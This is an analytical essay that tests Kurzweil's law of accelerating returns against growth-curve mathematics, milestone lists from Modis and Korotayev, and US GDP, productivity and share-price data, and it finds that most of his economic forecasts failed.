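# Kurzweil's case for accelerating technological change: the productivity, patent and GDP series and the objections to them

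## The argument and the growth curves it relies on

The law of accelerating returns is the thesis that technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next. Its author, Ray Kurzweil, is an American inventor born in 1948 who worked on print and speech recognition, devices for blind people and electronic synthesizers. He joined Google as a director of engineering in 2012. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recounts realising in the 1970s that most inventions fail because of bad timing. He began to model the progress of electronics, memory and communications so that a product would suit the components and markets of its launch year.

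Kurzweil presented the thesis in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), condensed it in a 2001 essay, supported it with dozens of charts in *The Singularity Is Near* and defended it again in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He uses "Singularity" to mean a future period, which he dates to 2045, when technological change will be fast enough to transform human life irreversibly.

*Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), reduces the economic part of Kurzweil's case to three claims: that income growth depends mainly on output per hour worked, that output per hour grows mainly through technical improvement, and that technical improvement should speed up because an artificial intelligence able to do research could improve itself. If all three hold, the growth rate of income should rise too, and long records of output, productivity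 and invention are the natural place to look for early signs of this.

### The law in Kurzweil's steps

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, states the law as a series of observations. In condensed form they run:

1. Evolution works by positive feedback. The more capable methods that come out of one stage go into making the next.
2. The rate of progress of an evolutionary process therefore increases exponentially, and so do its "returns", such as speed, cost-effectiveness or overall power.
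3. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it. This adds a second level of exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.
4. Biological evolution is one such process. Technological evolution is another, and grew out of it.
5. A paradigm, meaning one method of solving a problem, delivers exponential growth until its potential runs out. A new paradigm then takes over and the growth continues.

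Kurzweil's standard example of a paradigm is the shrinking of transistors on a chip. He counts it as the fifth paradigm in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

Kurzweil contrasts this "historical exponential" view with the "intuitive linear" view, in which most people, including experts, expect the coming decades to bring change at the pace of the last few years. The mistake is easy to make because a short piece of an exponential curve is almost straight. One of his examples in *The Singularity Is Near* is the human genome. By 1990 biochemists had spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and they doubted that the whole genome could be transcribed in only fifteen years. At a constant pace the job would take 10,000 years, but if output doubled every year, it would be finished in the fourteenth year.

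Kurzweil draws a much-quoted estimate from the same contrast. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate, the first hundred of them by about 2025. Both numbers follow if progress runs at twice the 2000 rate throughout the first decade, four times in the second and eight times in the third, which gives 20 years of progress by 2010, 40 more by 2020 and another 40 by 2025. If the rate instead doubles smoothly over each decade, the century brings closer to 15,000 years of progress, and the first hundred take 30 years. The difference hardly matters to the thesis. A bigger difficulty is that nobody can measure years of progress directly, so the claim has to rest on things that people have counted.

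### From a chart to a forecast

Kurzweil's argument from growth curves has five steps. He picks a quantity with a long record, such as calculations per second per $1,000. He plots it on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples (1, 10, 100, 1,000). He finds that the points lie near a straight line, or near one that curves upward. He attributes the lines from many fields to a single cause, the law of accelerating returns. Then he extends the lines into the future.

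*Growth in Genbank DNA Sequence Data, Base Pairs and Sequences*, a page on the 2005 book's companion website, lists 42 charts, most of them about computing and communications. Four carry the main economic evidence:

- real GDP, the value of the country's yearly output with price changes removed (page 98);
- GDP per person (page 99);
- output per hour in private manufacturing (page 101), for which *Private Manufacturing Output per Hour* cites an index from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics;
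- US patents granted (page 106), where *U.S. Patents Granted* specifies utility patents, the ordinary patents for inventions, as the US Patent and Trademark Office counts them.

These are four different quantities. GDP rises when the population grows, even if nobody becomes more productive. Output per hour in factories doesn't measure productivity in hospitals or shops. Patents are legal rights, and their number depends partly on how many people apply. FAI objects that Kurzweil tends to leave open which of the economic measures his law is supposed to govern.

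The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked early on whether Kurzweil picked points to fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil, in *One Half an Argument*, replied that the exponential trends become clearer as he adds points, and asked whether Lanier really thought there was a calculating device of about 1901 with better price-performance than those of 2001. That is a fair answer about the points within one series, but it doesn't settle which series to include. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, gives the top speed of a human traveller as a series that Kurzweil's method would miss. That speed rose from about 35 miles per hour on horseback to 24,816 aboard Apollo 10 in 1969, through a succession of new paradigms (trains, cars, aircraft and rockets), and then levelled off. Kurzweil's charts show that exponential trends exist, but to show that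 they are the rule, he would also have to count the trends that stopped.

### Five growth curves

Identifying a growth pattern from a chart requires telling apart curves that can look much alike. Every curve in the table below starts at 100 and initially grows by 2% a year. The rates are compounded continuously, so a constant 2% rate produces 2.02% growth over a full year. The variable *t* is the number of years elapsed, and *e* is a constant equal to about 2.718.

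| Curve | Example | Growth rate over the century | Year 25 | Year 50 | Year 100 | On a log plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 + 2t | falls from 2% to 0.7% | 150 | 200 | 300 | rises less and less steeply |
| Exponential | 100 · e^(0.02t) | stays at 2% | 165 | 272 | 739 | straight line |
| Double exponential | 100 · e^(2(e^(0.01t) − 1)) | rises from 2% to 5.4% | 176 | 366 | 3,108 | bends upward |
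| Hyperbolic | 100 / (1 − 0.02t) | rises without limit by year 50 | 200 | infinite | none | bends upward, vertical at year 50 |
| Logistic | 1,000 / (1 + 9e^(−0.0222t)) | falls from 2% to 1.1% | 162 | 252 | 506 | nearly straight, then flattens |

The last column follows from one fact. On a log plot, the steepness of a curve at any point is its percentage growth rate.

**Linear growth**, y = a + bt, adds the same amount *b* every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) found that chess programs' Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing skill, rose almost linearly for more than 30 years while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. The growth in skill looks linear partly because of the unit. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning 64% of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further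 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8. When a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially.

**Exponential growth**, y = a · e^(rt), has a constant rate *r* and so a constant doubling time, 0.693 divided by *r*. At 2% a year, the doubling time is about 35 years.

**Double exponential growth** has a rate that itself grows exponentially, r · e^(kt), which gives y = a · e^((r/k)(e^(kt) − 1)). Kurzweil reports this pattern for computing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century on a log scale, expecting a straight line, and got an upward curve. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 (26% growth a year), every two years until 1966 (41%), and every year by the time of the essay (100%).

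In **hyperbolic growth**, y = a / (1 − rt), the growth rate rises in proportion to the level reached. In the table's example, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. Becker recalls a famous case from 1960, when researchers at the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of human population data and found that it became infinite on November 13, 2026. They were joking about the conclusion. Population growth peaked at 2.2% a year in 1963 and had fallen to 0.9% by 2023, when there were about eight billion people.

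Of these five curves, only the hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, which is what mathematicians mean by a singularity. Kurzweil explains the word with a hyperbola, y = 1/x, but says that the growth rates he forecasts stay finite. His charts also follow more than one type of curve. *The 21st Century Singularity* places Kurzweil's list of evolutionary and technological milestones on a hyperbolic curve, though he describes their trend as exponential.

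**Logistic growth**, y = K / (1 + A · e^(−rt)), has a ceiling *K*, and its relative growth rate, r(1 − y/K), falls towards zero as y approaches K. The yearly additions are largest at half the ceiling, around year 99 in the example. Early on, the curve is very hard to distinguish from an exponential. After 25 years the logistic curve stands at 162 and the exponential at 165, a difference that ordinary measurement error can hide.

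One weakness of log plots is that they make large differences look small. On a chart that spans ten powers of ten, a 10% change takes up 0.4% of the height. A decade of growth at 3% instead of 2% changes the final level by about 10%, so an economist could miss a serious slump or boom on such a chart. The straight-line test also requires a linear time axis, as Kurzweil (2006) insists in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. He says that on a log-log plot, where the time axis is also logarithmic, a straight line shows only that past events came faster and faster, and that nobody can validly extend the line.

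### Growth and acceleration

Kurzweil often uses "accelerating" for plain exponential growth. The 2001 essay describes one of its formulas as giving "'accelerating' (i.e., exponentially growing) returns". This is correct in the sense that the yearly additions get larger. An economy that starts at 100 and grows at a continuous rate of 2% a year adds about 2 in the first year and nearly 15 in the hundredth, when it reaches 739. But its growth rate stays at 2%, and each doubling takes about 35 years.

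Acceleration in the stricter sense requires a rising growth rate. If the same economy's growth rate rose from 2% to 3% after fifty years, the economy would end the century at 1,218, and its line on a log plot would become visibly steeper at the halfway point.

The law contains both ideas. Step 2 says that returns increase exponentially, which requires only a constant percentage growth rate. Even a pace of progress that doubles every decade is compatible with steady growth of about 7% a year. The growing resources of step 3 should push that rate up. A straight GDP line on a log plot is therefore consistent with exponential growth but counts against a rising growth rate, at least for the years on the chart. The forecasts of an economic transformation depend on a rising rate, because an economy that keeps growing at 2% a year will go on doubling every 35 years, as it did before.

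Economic history contains examples of both exponential growth, which has a constant rate, and accelerating growth, which has a rising one. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reports that GDP per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while the growth rate of world output has risen significantly over the last 10,000 years. Whether an analyst finds acceleration therefore depends on the economies and period examined.

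### Why an exponential has no knee

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil writes that technology is beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", when an exponential trend becomes noticeable and, soon after, explosive. He marks the knee on a chart with linear axes, at the point where the nearly flat line turns sharply up.

The knee in an exponential curve is a product of the chart's scale. A quantity that doubles every year is 1,024 times higher after ten years, so moving ten years along the curve has the same effect as shrinking the vertical axis by a factor of 1,024. Stretches of equal length therefore have the same shape once they are rescaled. If readers see the knee where the curve reaches a tenth of the chart's height, it always lies 3.3 doublings before the right-hand edge. For an economy growing at 2% a year, this is 115 years, so a chart that ends in 1900 has its knee around 1785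 and one that ends in 2000 has it around 1885.

Kurzweil's own data show this effect. He charts the number of DNA base pairs in GenBank, a public archive of genetic sequences, and the companion page gives the yearly figures, which rise from 680,338 in 1982 to about 101 million in 1992 and 28.5 billion in 2002. On a chart with linear axes that ends in 1992, growth seems to take off around 1986. If the chart is extended to 2002, growth seems to take off in 1998 or 1999, and the entire first decade, including the earlier apparent take-off, looks flat because it lies within the lowest 0.4% of the chart.

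The writer Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that if the Singularity is the near-vertical part of an exponential curve on a chart with linear axes, it appears wherever the chart ends, so an observer in any century would have thought it was close. Kelly reproduces drawings by Philip Winston, who extended one curve ten years at a time. With each extension, the part that had looked nearly vertical looks flat, and a new near-vertical part appears at the end of the chart.

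Kurzweil concedes in his reply that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but he locates the knee in its effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 80 million looked identical on a log plot but changed far more lives. A reader commenting on *singularity is near* (2005), a blog post, defended the knee similarly, citing the pocket calculators that people began to buy in the 1970s, but admitted that such a knee "eludes formalism" and is shaky ground for prediction. The reader is right on both counts. A technology may well reach a level at which it starts to matter to everyone, but that level depends on what people do with the technology and can't be read off a growth curve in advance.

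Unlike an exponential, a logistic curve, or S-curve, has a special point, where it begins to fall below the exponential it has been following. Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, suggests reading Kurzweil's knee as this point and calculates that only about one further factor of ten in growth would then remain, which would undermine the forecast. This is consistent with the logistic formula, in which the curve is 10% below its early exponential exactly when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling.

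## Lists of milestones and the time between them

Kurzweil's broadest evidence for acceleration is a set of four charts near the start of *The Singularity Is Near*. They plot the time between successive major events, from the early universe to the World Wide Web, and contain no economic figures. If the intervals keep getting shorter, major events are happening more and more often.

### The "Countdown to Singularity" charts

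Each point on the first chart is an event, with its age in years on the horizontal axis and the number of years until the next event on the list on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic. The origin of life is near one end, two billion years before the first complex cells. The personal computer is at the other end, fourteen years before the Web. The points in between lie close to a straight line. The Web has no point because an event can be plotted only after the next one has happened.

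The second chart shows the same events with a linear time axis. Kurzweil chose these events, and he offers the third chart as proof that the line doesn't depend on his choice. The third chart overlays fifteen lists of key events, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" and lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. The points form a thicker band with the same slope.

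The fourth chart, by Theodore Modis, a physicist who runs a forecasting firm, merges most of these lists into one. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis collected thirteen lists containing 302 dates. He sorted the dates into time buckets that widen towards the past, choosing widths so that each bucket caught one cluster. He used the peak of each cluster to date a "canonical milestone" and found 28 of them, starting with the big bang. The table shows the last nine, with ages counted back from 2000.

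| Canonical milestone | Age in years | Years to the next | Interval as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cities | 11,000 | 6,093 | 55% |
| Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Greek democracy, Buddha | 2,437 | 997 | 41% |
| Zero and decimals | 1,440 | 901 | 63% |
| Printing press, scientific method | 539 | 316 | 59% |
| Steam engine | 223 | 123 | 55% |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 100 | 50 | 50% |
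| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | – | – |

The data are weakest at the recent end of the series, which matters most for any forecast. Of the twelve lists by other people, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and Modis added a thirteenth list of his own partly to fill that gap. In his later chapter, Modis concedes that he supplied the dates for Boyer's list, that the other lists heavily influenced his own, and that one source was a biology professor's class assignment posted on the internet.

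### Drum's extension of the line

Kevin Drum, a journalist who agreed with much of Kurzweil's book, noticed in 2005 that the first chart stops about thirty years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then be about a week apart. He asked why, in that case, the Singularity was still forty years away. His result follows from the slope of the line. If each interval is about half the age of the event that begins it, an event from two weeks ago should have had a successor one week ago.

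Kurzweil replied by email that it is wrong to extend a line on a log-log plot. The time axis can't continue into the future in any case, because it runs through 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years before the present and never reaches zero. He pointed instead to another of his charts, which has a linear time axis and shows how long successive communication technologies, from the telephone to the mobile phone, took to reach mass use. The following year, he called Drum's extension "utterly invalid".

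Kurzweil is right that the line can't be extended into the future, but Drum extended it only over thirty years that had already passed. A line that describes past acceleration should describe those years too.

The reply also creates a problem for the milestone charts. Kurzweil's second chart has the linear time axis that he requires, but its points don't form a straight line. They stay high for billions of years and then drop sharply at the right-hand edge. By Kurzweil's own rule, nobody can use the milestones to forecast anything, although he titled the charts "Countdown to Singularity". The chart of adoption times may support a forecast, but it covers only a handful of consumer products over little more than a century, and Kurzweil can't strengthen that forecast by citing a trend that goes back to the origin of life.

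### How a choice of events can produce the line

A more basic objection is that the straight line may come from the way people choose events. Suppose a list-maker spaces events evenly on a logarithmic timeline. Each event then has a fixed fraction *r* of the age of the one before it. If one event happened *t* years ago, the next happened *rt* years ago, and the interval between them is

interval = t − rt = (1 − r) · t

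Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(interval) = log(t) + log(1 − r)

On a log-log plot, this is a straight line with a slope of exactly one, and *r* affects only its height. The derivation uses no information about historical events.

For example, there is no acceleration in a world where one equally important event has occurred every hundred years for the past 12,800 years. If someone listing eight of these events picks the ones from 12,800, 6,400, 3,200, 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago, the intervals on the list are 6,400 years, then 3,200, then 1,600, and so on down to 100. Plotted in Kurzweil's way, these intervals form a straight line that appears to show acceleration.

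The 2006 blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* set out this derivation and tested it on Modis's data. A straight-line fit of interval against age gave an r-squared of 0.7, but it used linear scales, on which a few events from billions of years ago dominate the result. Dividing each interval by the event's age gives every milestone equal weight and makes the pattern much clearer. In 26 of Modis's 27 cases, the interval is between 35% and 75% of the event's age, and in the most recent it is 90%. Modis's milestones are therefore close to evenly spaced in logarithmic time, as expected if the objection is correct.

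People may choose events in this way because a timeline that covers billions of years and still has room for the reader's own lifetime almost has to be logarithmic. Memory may have a similar effect. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber listed events that came at shorter and shorter intervals and seemed to converge within a few decades, then asked whether the pattern was a by-product of how people remember. A follow-up essay, *2006* (2007), proposes as a general rule that people and history books give equal space to stretches of the past that get exponentially longer with distance. This would also explain why every age has had prophets who thought the end was near. Modis himself, playing devil's advocate at the end of his chapter, writes that fading memory would by itself "suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones".

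In The Technium, Kelly applies his argument that the Singularity always looks near to Drum's version of the chart. He writes that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have shown a singularity in 1800. This is true only if Franklin had drawn up his own list, because Modis's milestones don't stay on the line when counted back from 1800. The interval from the invention of zero to the printing press is 73% of the earlier event's age, and the interval from the press to the steam engine is 93%. Franklin would have needed extra events from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries to straighten the line, and the blog post argues that he would have found them. It suggests that someone living in 1600 would have listed as many earth-shattering events from the previous century as people today list from the twentieth.

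Lists written in earlier centuries could help separate the two explanations. If change has really accelerated, chroniclers in 1600 or 1800 should have found their own recent past less eventful than modern list-makers find the twentieth century. If the pattern comes from selection, they too should have crowded events into the decades just before they wrote. The lists on Kurzweil's chart can't provide this test because they all date from within a few decades of 2000.

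The chart would look much the same whether or not technological change had accelerated, so it is very weak evidence of acceleration. The objection doesn't show that the pace of change has been steady, though. Technology surely changes faster today than it did 50,000 years ago, when, as Kurzweil notes, little happened in a thousand years.

### Whether fifteen lists remove the problem

Combining fifteen lists protects against one person's odd choices, but not against a bias that all the list-makers share. Two of the lists also have the same author, Modis.

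Sagan's list shows how strongly a timeline's format can affect its contents. His calendar compresses the history of the universe into one year. If the universe is 15 billion years old, as in Modis's version, a calendar day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. Fourteen consecutive entries, from the start of the Cambrian period to the first hominids, are roughly one day apart. The last eleven, from the first dynasties of Sumer and Egypt to the present, are roughly one second apart. Neither run shows any acceleration. Modis noticed this and suspected that Sagan was filling the calendar slot by slot.

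Modis's method of merging the lists adds to the effect. Buckets that widen in proportion to age, with one cluster in each, will produce milestones roughly evenly spaced in logarithmic time. Modis says he chose the buckets after seeing clusters in the data, and the separate lists on Kurzweil's third chart slope the same way without merging. The buckets therefore don't fully explain the slope, but they make the merged line look tidier than the separate lists.

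*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) started the list again with 128 dates from human history, 25 of which Modis took from ChatGPT's answers and edited. He again used buckets that widen with age. In the earlier table, *Homo sapiens* emerged 555,000 years before 2000 and people tamed fire 325,000 years before. In the table in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), fire comes first, at 700,000 years, and *Homo sapiens* follows at 300,000. Yet the spacing has hardly changed. Up to the arrival of the Internet, every interval but the last is between 44% and 75% of the event's age. If the spacing reflected the real timing of these events, a correction this large should have changed it.

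Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re*, objects that Kurzweil puts the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals appeared, on the same curve as modern inventions, as though they were all the same kind of thing. The charts do require something like this, because the interval between events measures the pace of change only if the events are equally important. Modis states this assumption openly and defends it by arguing that milestones of the highest importance must be comparably important, but he has no independent measure of importance to check this against.

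Lanier also shows how easily other lists lead to other conclusions. A pessimist could list Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and the failed Mars missions of the 1990s, and conclude that space exploration is dying out. His other example, like Kurzweil's chart, lists events that came faster and faster: the American Revolution, the Civil War, votes for women, the civil rights movement, the anti-war movement and women's liberation. They seemed to be heading for a moral singularity in about 1969, but social change did not become infinite that year.

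### Korotayev's hyperbola

Andrey Korotayev, a researcher at HSE University in Moscow, accepts the milestones and disputes Kurzweil's description of the curve. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, used Modis's dates because he couldn't trace the source of Kurzweil's own list. Following the physicist Alexander Panov, he turned each interval into a rate, so that an interval of 50 years became 0.02 milestones per year. The best-fitting curve was

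y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where *t* is the calendar year and *y* is the number of milestones per year. The fit has an r-squared of 0.999, compared with 0.28 for an exponential curve. According to the formula, milestones came about once in a thousand years around AD 29 and about once a century around 1829.

Korotayev's curve is a hyperbola, and it shows acceleration in the strict sense. The rate of milestones doubles each time the remaining years to 2029 halve. This takes 100 years starting from 1829 and 12 starting from 2005, which is close to Kurzweil's ten-year doubling time for the rate of progress. The next two doublings on the hyperbola take six years and three, whereas on an exponential curve each would also take a decade.

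The selection effect would also produce this formula. If each interval is (1 − *r*) times the event's age, the rate is 1/((1 − *r*) × age). When *r* is close to one half, this is about 2/age, a hyperbola with nearly the same numerator as Korotayev's. Its singular date would be the year from which the list-maker counts, in this case 2000. The fitted date is later mainly because the 45-year interval before the Internet is longer than the pattern predicts. The r-squared can't distinguish the two dates. It is still about 0.999 when the singular date is set at 2000, because 29 years makes no visible difference to events that are thousands or billions of years old.

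Korotayev fitted a curve to a separate list compiled by Panov and got a singular date of 2027. He treats the agreement between the two lists' dates as evidence of a real regularity in evolution. But two people who compile lists at around the same time, and who both tend to favour recent events, would probably get similar dates.

Korotayev interprets 2029 as an inflection point, after which the pace of change will slow over the long term. He sees no reason to expect even a very large speed-up near that date, let alone infinite change. Korotayev (2025) keeps both the date and this interpretation in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*. The formula has no inflection point, so the slowdown is a judgement about what will happen when the formula stops working, as it must.

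### The milestones due by 2025

Modis wrote in 2012 that the exponential pattern required more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century, a claim that can now be checked. His list has three milestones for that century, dated to about 1900, 1950 and 1995, so the pattern would require at least four in 2025.

Modis's claim is false for steady exponential growth and would hold only for a curve that became infinite very soon after 2025. Modis's own exponential fit puts milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days by 2022, and infinite change less than a year later, which leaves nothing to count in 2025. The fit is exponential in the number of the milestone, with each interval a little under half the previous one. Such intervals add up to a finite total, so in calendar time the curve is close to a hyperbola. Korotayev's version gives about 3.1 milestones for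 the twentieth century and 0.6 for 2025. If the rate doubles every decade, as Kurzweil assumes, 2025 brings nearly six years of progress at the 2000 rate, compared with twenty for the entire twentieth century.

The broader point, that milestones were overdue, has more support. In a later update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reported that the exponential trend had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 and that none had appeared. His 2025 paper adds one, the emergence of AI, which he dates to 2023. That is 28 years after the Internet, whereas his exponential fit predicted about 14 years and Korotayev's curve about 17. The previous interval was 45 years, so the milestones on Modis's list are still getting closer together, but more slowly than either curve predicts. Modis, who favours an S-curve, expects the next milestone around 2050.

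Even this test depends on how the list-maker groups events. Korotayev's curve predicts nearly six milestones between 1995 and the end of 2026, and Modis counts one. In 2012 Modis doubted a suggestion that Facebook belonged on the list. His 2026 table includes social media, but combines it with AI and big data as a single milestone. Someone who counted these three separately, and added smartphones and gene editing, would have five, close to the curve's prediction. Until someone sets a rule for what counts as a milestone before the events happen, the lists can't show whether the predicted acceleration has happened.

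## United States GDP and the forecasts drawn from it

Statisticians use published rules to decide what counts towards GDP, and they apply the same rules to every year. That makes the national accounts better evidence than a list of milestones, whose compiler can choose the events. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil charts real GDP and GDP per person on log plots. Both rise in almost straight lines, and he presents them as signs that the law of accelerating returns governs the economy as well as computing.

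### What the two charts show

The GDP figures come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). Its annual series begins in 1929 and Kurzweil's charts end in the early 2000s, so the charts cover about 75 years. The BEA's *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* (2026) expresses each year's output as a percentage of output in 2017. The index rose from 6.1 in 1929 to 71.9 in 2000, a nearly twelvefold increase that averages 3.5% a year. Output fell by 26% between 1929 and 1933 and then almost doubled between 1939 and 1944. On a log plot, these swings appear as a dip and a bump in a line that otherwise rises at a fairly even slope.

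The table gives average yearly growth by period, calculated from the BEA index. The rates for GDP per person come from the World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for the United States* (2025), which covers 1960 to 2024.

| Period | Real GDP | Real GDP per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1929–1950 | 3.5% | – |
| 1950–1960 | 3.6% | – |
| 1960–1970 | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| 1970–1980 | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.3% | 2.3% |
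| 1990–2000 | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| 2000–2010 | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| 2010–2019 | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 2019–2025 | 2.4% | 1.8% (to 2024) |

Growth was roughly steady in the years Kurzweil charted. It was fastest in the 1960s and barely changed from decade to decade between 1970 and 2000. It slowed after 2000. If GDP had kept growing at its 1929–2000 rate, the index would have reached about 172 in 2025, but it stood at 122, 29% lower. Modis interprets the slowdown in rich countries as an S-curve nearing its ceiling.

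Figures for earlier decades show a similar pattern. Crestmont Research's *Economy GDP R By Decade* (2025) puts growth in GDP per person at 1.9% a year in the first half of the twentieth century, 2.4% in the second half and 1.4% since 2000. In *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, the economist Robert Gordon calculates that it averaged 2.0% a year from 1891 to 2007. He predicted only 0.9% a year for the 25 to 40 years after 2007, partly because an ageing population would work fewer hours per person. World Bank figures show average growth of 1.2% a year from 2007 to 2024, which is so far above Gordon's forecast but well below the earlier average.

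The growth rate did rise earlier in US history. A reader's comment on Econlib's *nonlinear think* (2004) gives real GDP per person as $1,420 in 1800, $4,310 in 1900 and $34,758 in 2000. These figures imply growth of 1.1% a year in the nineteenth century and 2.1% in the twentieth. This is acceleration in the strict sense, but the rate took about a century to double. Gordon's average also suggests that most of the increase came before the period Kurzweil's charts cover.

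### The "second level" of growth

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil went further than the charts. He argued that the economy's growth rate was itself growing exponentially, and that nobody had noticed because this second level of growth had been in its early phase until the 1990s. As evidence he cited labour productivity, which had grown by 1.6% a year until 1994 and 2.4% a year afterwards, and which rose at an annual rate of 5.3% in one quarter of 2000. He drew several forecasts from this:

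- The underlying growth rate would continue to double about every decade.
- In less than a year, the economy would be capable of growing by more than 3.5% a year without causing inflation. Kurzweil described 3.5% as the "speed limit" of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.
- Recessions would still happen, but they would probably be shallow and short.
- Share prices would triple if investors took exponential growth into account.

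Growth picked up in the late 1990s, with the BEA index rising by 2.7% in 1995 and 4.8% in 1999. But growth averaged 4.3% over the five years to 2000, compared with 5.9% over the five years to 1966. The 1960s boom didn't lead to permanently faster growth, so five good years in the 1990s are weak evidence of a second exponential. In 2001, the year the essay appeared, growth fell to 1.0%.

Kurzweil didn't say what growth rate the doubling would start from. If it started from 3.5% in 2000, growth would reach 7% in 2010, 14% in 2020 and 28% in 2030. GDP in 2025 would then be about nine times its 2000 level if the rate rose smoothly, or more than five times if it stepped up only once a decade, compared with the actual figure of 1.7 times.

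The rule also fails when applied to earlier decades. Kurzweil wrote that the growth rate would "continue to double", which implies that it had already been doubling. In that case growth would have been 1.75% in 1990, less than 0.9% in 1980 and about 0.03% in 1930. The economy would have grown by about 65% between 1929 and 2000, but Kurzweil's own chart shows it growing nearly twelvefold.

A different formula could fit the twentieth century better. Suppose growth has a steady part of 3% a year and a second part that starts at 0.1% and doubles every decade. The second part would add only 0.8 percentage points after thirty years, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of booms and recessions, and 3.2 points after fifty. This may be what Kurzweil meant by an early phase. But the total growth rate would then take about fifty years to double for the first time, and no one could tell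 from a chart of the early decades whether the second part existed.

The forecast about recessions looked good at first, because the 2001 recession was mild. Then GDP fell by 2.6% in 2009, the largest yearly drop since the end of the Second World War, and did not return to its 2008 level until 2010. It fell again in 2020, by 2.1%, during the pandemic.

Kurzweil was especially scornful of projections for Social Security, the US public pension system. He said they assumed fixed growth of 3.5% a year for the next fifty years, and he called this naive because he expected much faster growth. Growth averaged 2.1% a year over the first 25 of those years, below the 3.5% he considered much too low.

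### The $40 trillion in shares

Kurzweil opened the essay by promising readers $40 trillion, the amount by which he thought the world's shares were undervalued. He put their value at about $20 trillion and said that, according to his models, they should be worth three times as much. He argued that share prices depend on expected growth and that investors were expecting too little.

He didn't publish the models, but a standard formula shows how growth affects the price of a share. If a company pays a dividend *D* next year, the dividend grows at a constant rate *g* for ever, and investors require a yearly return *r*, then

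price = D / (r − g)

With a required return of 7% and growth of 3.5%, the price is about 29 times the dividend. For the price to triple, investors would have to expect permanent growth of about 5.8%. A modest change in expected growth can therefore justify a large change in price, which supports the general idea.

However, the formula doesn't give a threefold increase if growth doubles every decade. Starting from 3.5%, growth would reach the required return of 7% in 2010 and then exceed it, so the value of the future dividends would be infinite. To get a finite price, Kurzweil would need to assume that growth eventually slows or that investors demand a higher return, which they might well do, since very fast growth would probably raise interest rates. The $40 trillion figure depends on assumptions like these, which the essay leaves out.

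Kurzweil expected investors to adopt his view gradually over several years and so produce a "strong continuing updraft for the market". US share prices had already peaked in March 2000, and they kept falling until October 2002. They have risen a great deal since, but that doesn't support his claim that investors in 2001 were underestimating economic growth. Growth over the next 25 years was slower than the 3.5% he considered far too cautious.

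The economist Arnold Kling (2005), in *Kurzweilomics*, applied the same idea to the "equity premium puzzle". Shares have historically earned much more than fixed-interest securities, and economists wonder why investors didn't buy more shares until the advantage shrank. Kling suggested that investors may keep forecasting steady growth in an accelerating economy, so high profits keep surprising them. This would explain the premium only if the growth rate had kept rising, which it hadn't in the United States.

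### Kling's projection for 2025

Kling also turned Kurzweil's thesis into a forecast that later data could test. He used labour productivity, because output per worker determines wages and living standards over time. Productivity had grown by an average of 1.6% a year from 1960 to 1992, more than 3% in the late 1990s and about 3.8% from 2001 to 2004, but economists typically forecast about 2% for the coming decades.

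Kling reasoned that if the rate of technological innovation doubles every decade, productivity growth should double too. He started from 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005, which gave 7% a year in the decade to 2015 and 14% in the decade to 2025. Productivity would then rise 7.3-fold over the two decades after 2005, and average income per person would rise from $35,000 to more than $250,000 in 2005 prices.

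The next table compares this with the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' index *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2025), which ends in 2024. The last row adds the 2025 growth of 2.3% that the bureau reports for the slightly broader *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026).

| Decade | Kling's yearly rate | Actual yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2005 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 2005–2015 | 7% | 1.6% |
| 2015–2025 | 14% | 1.9% |

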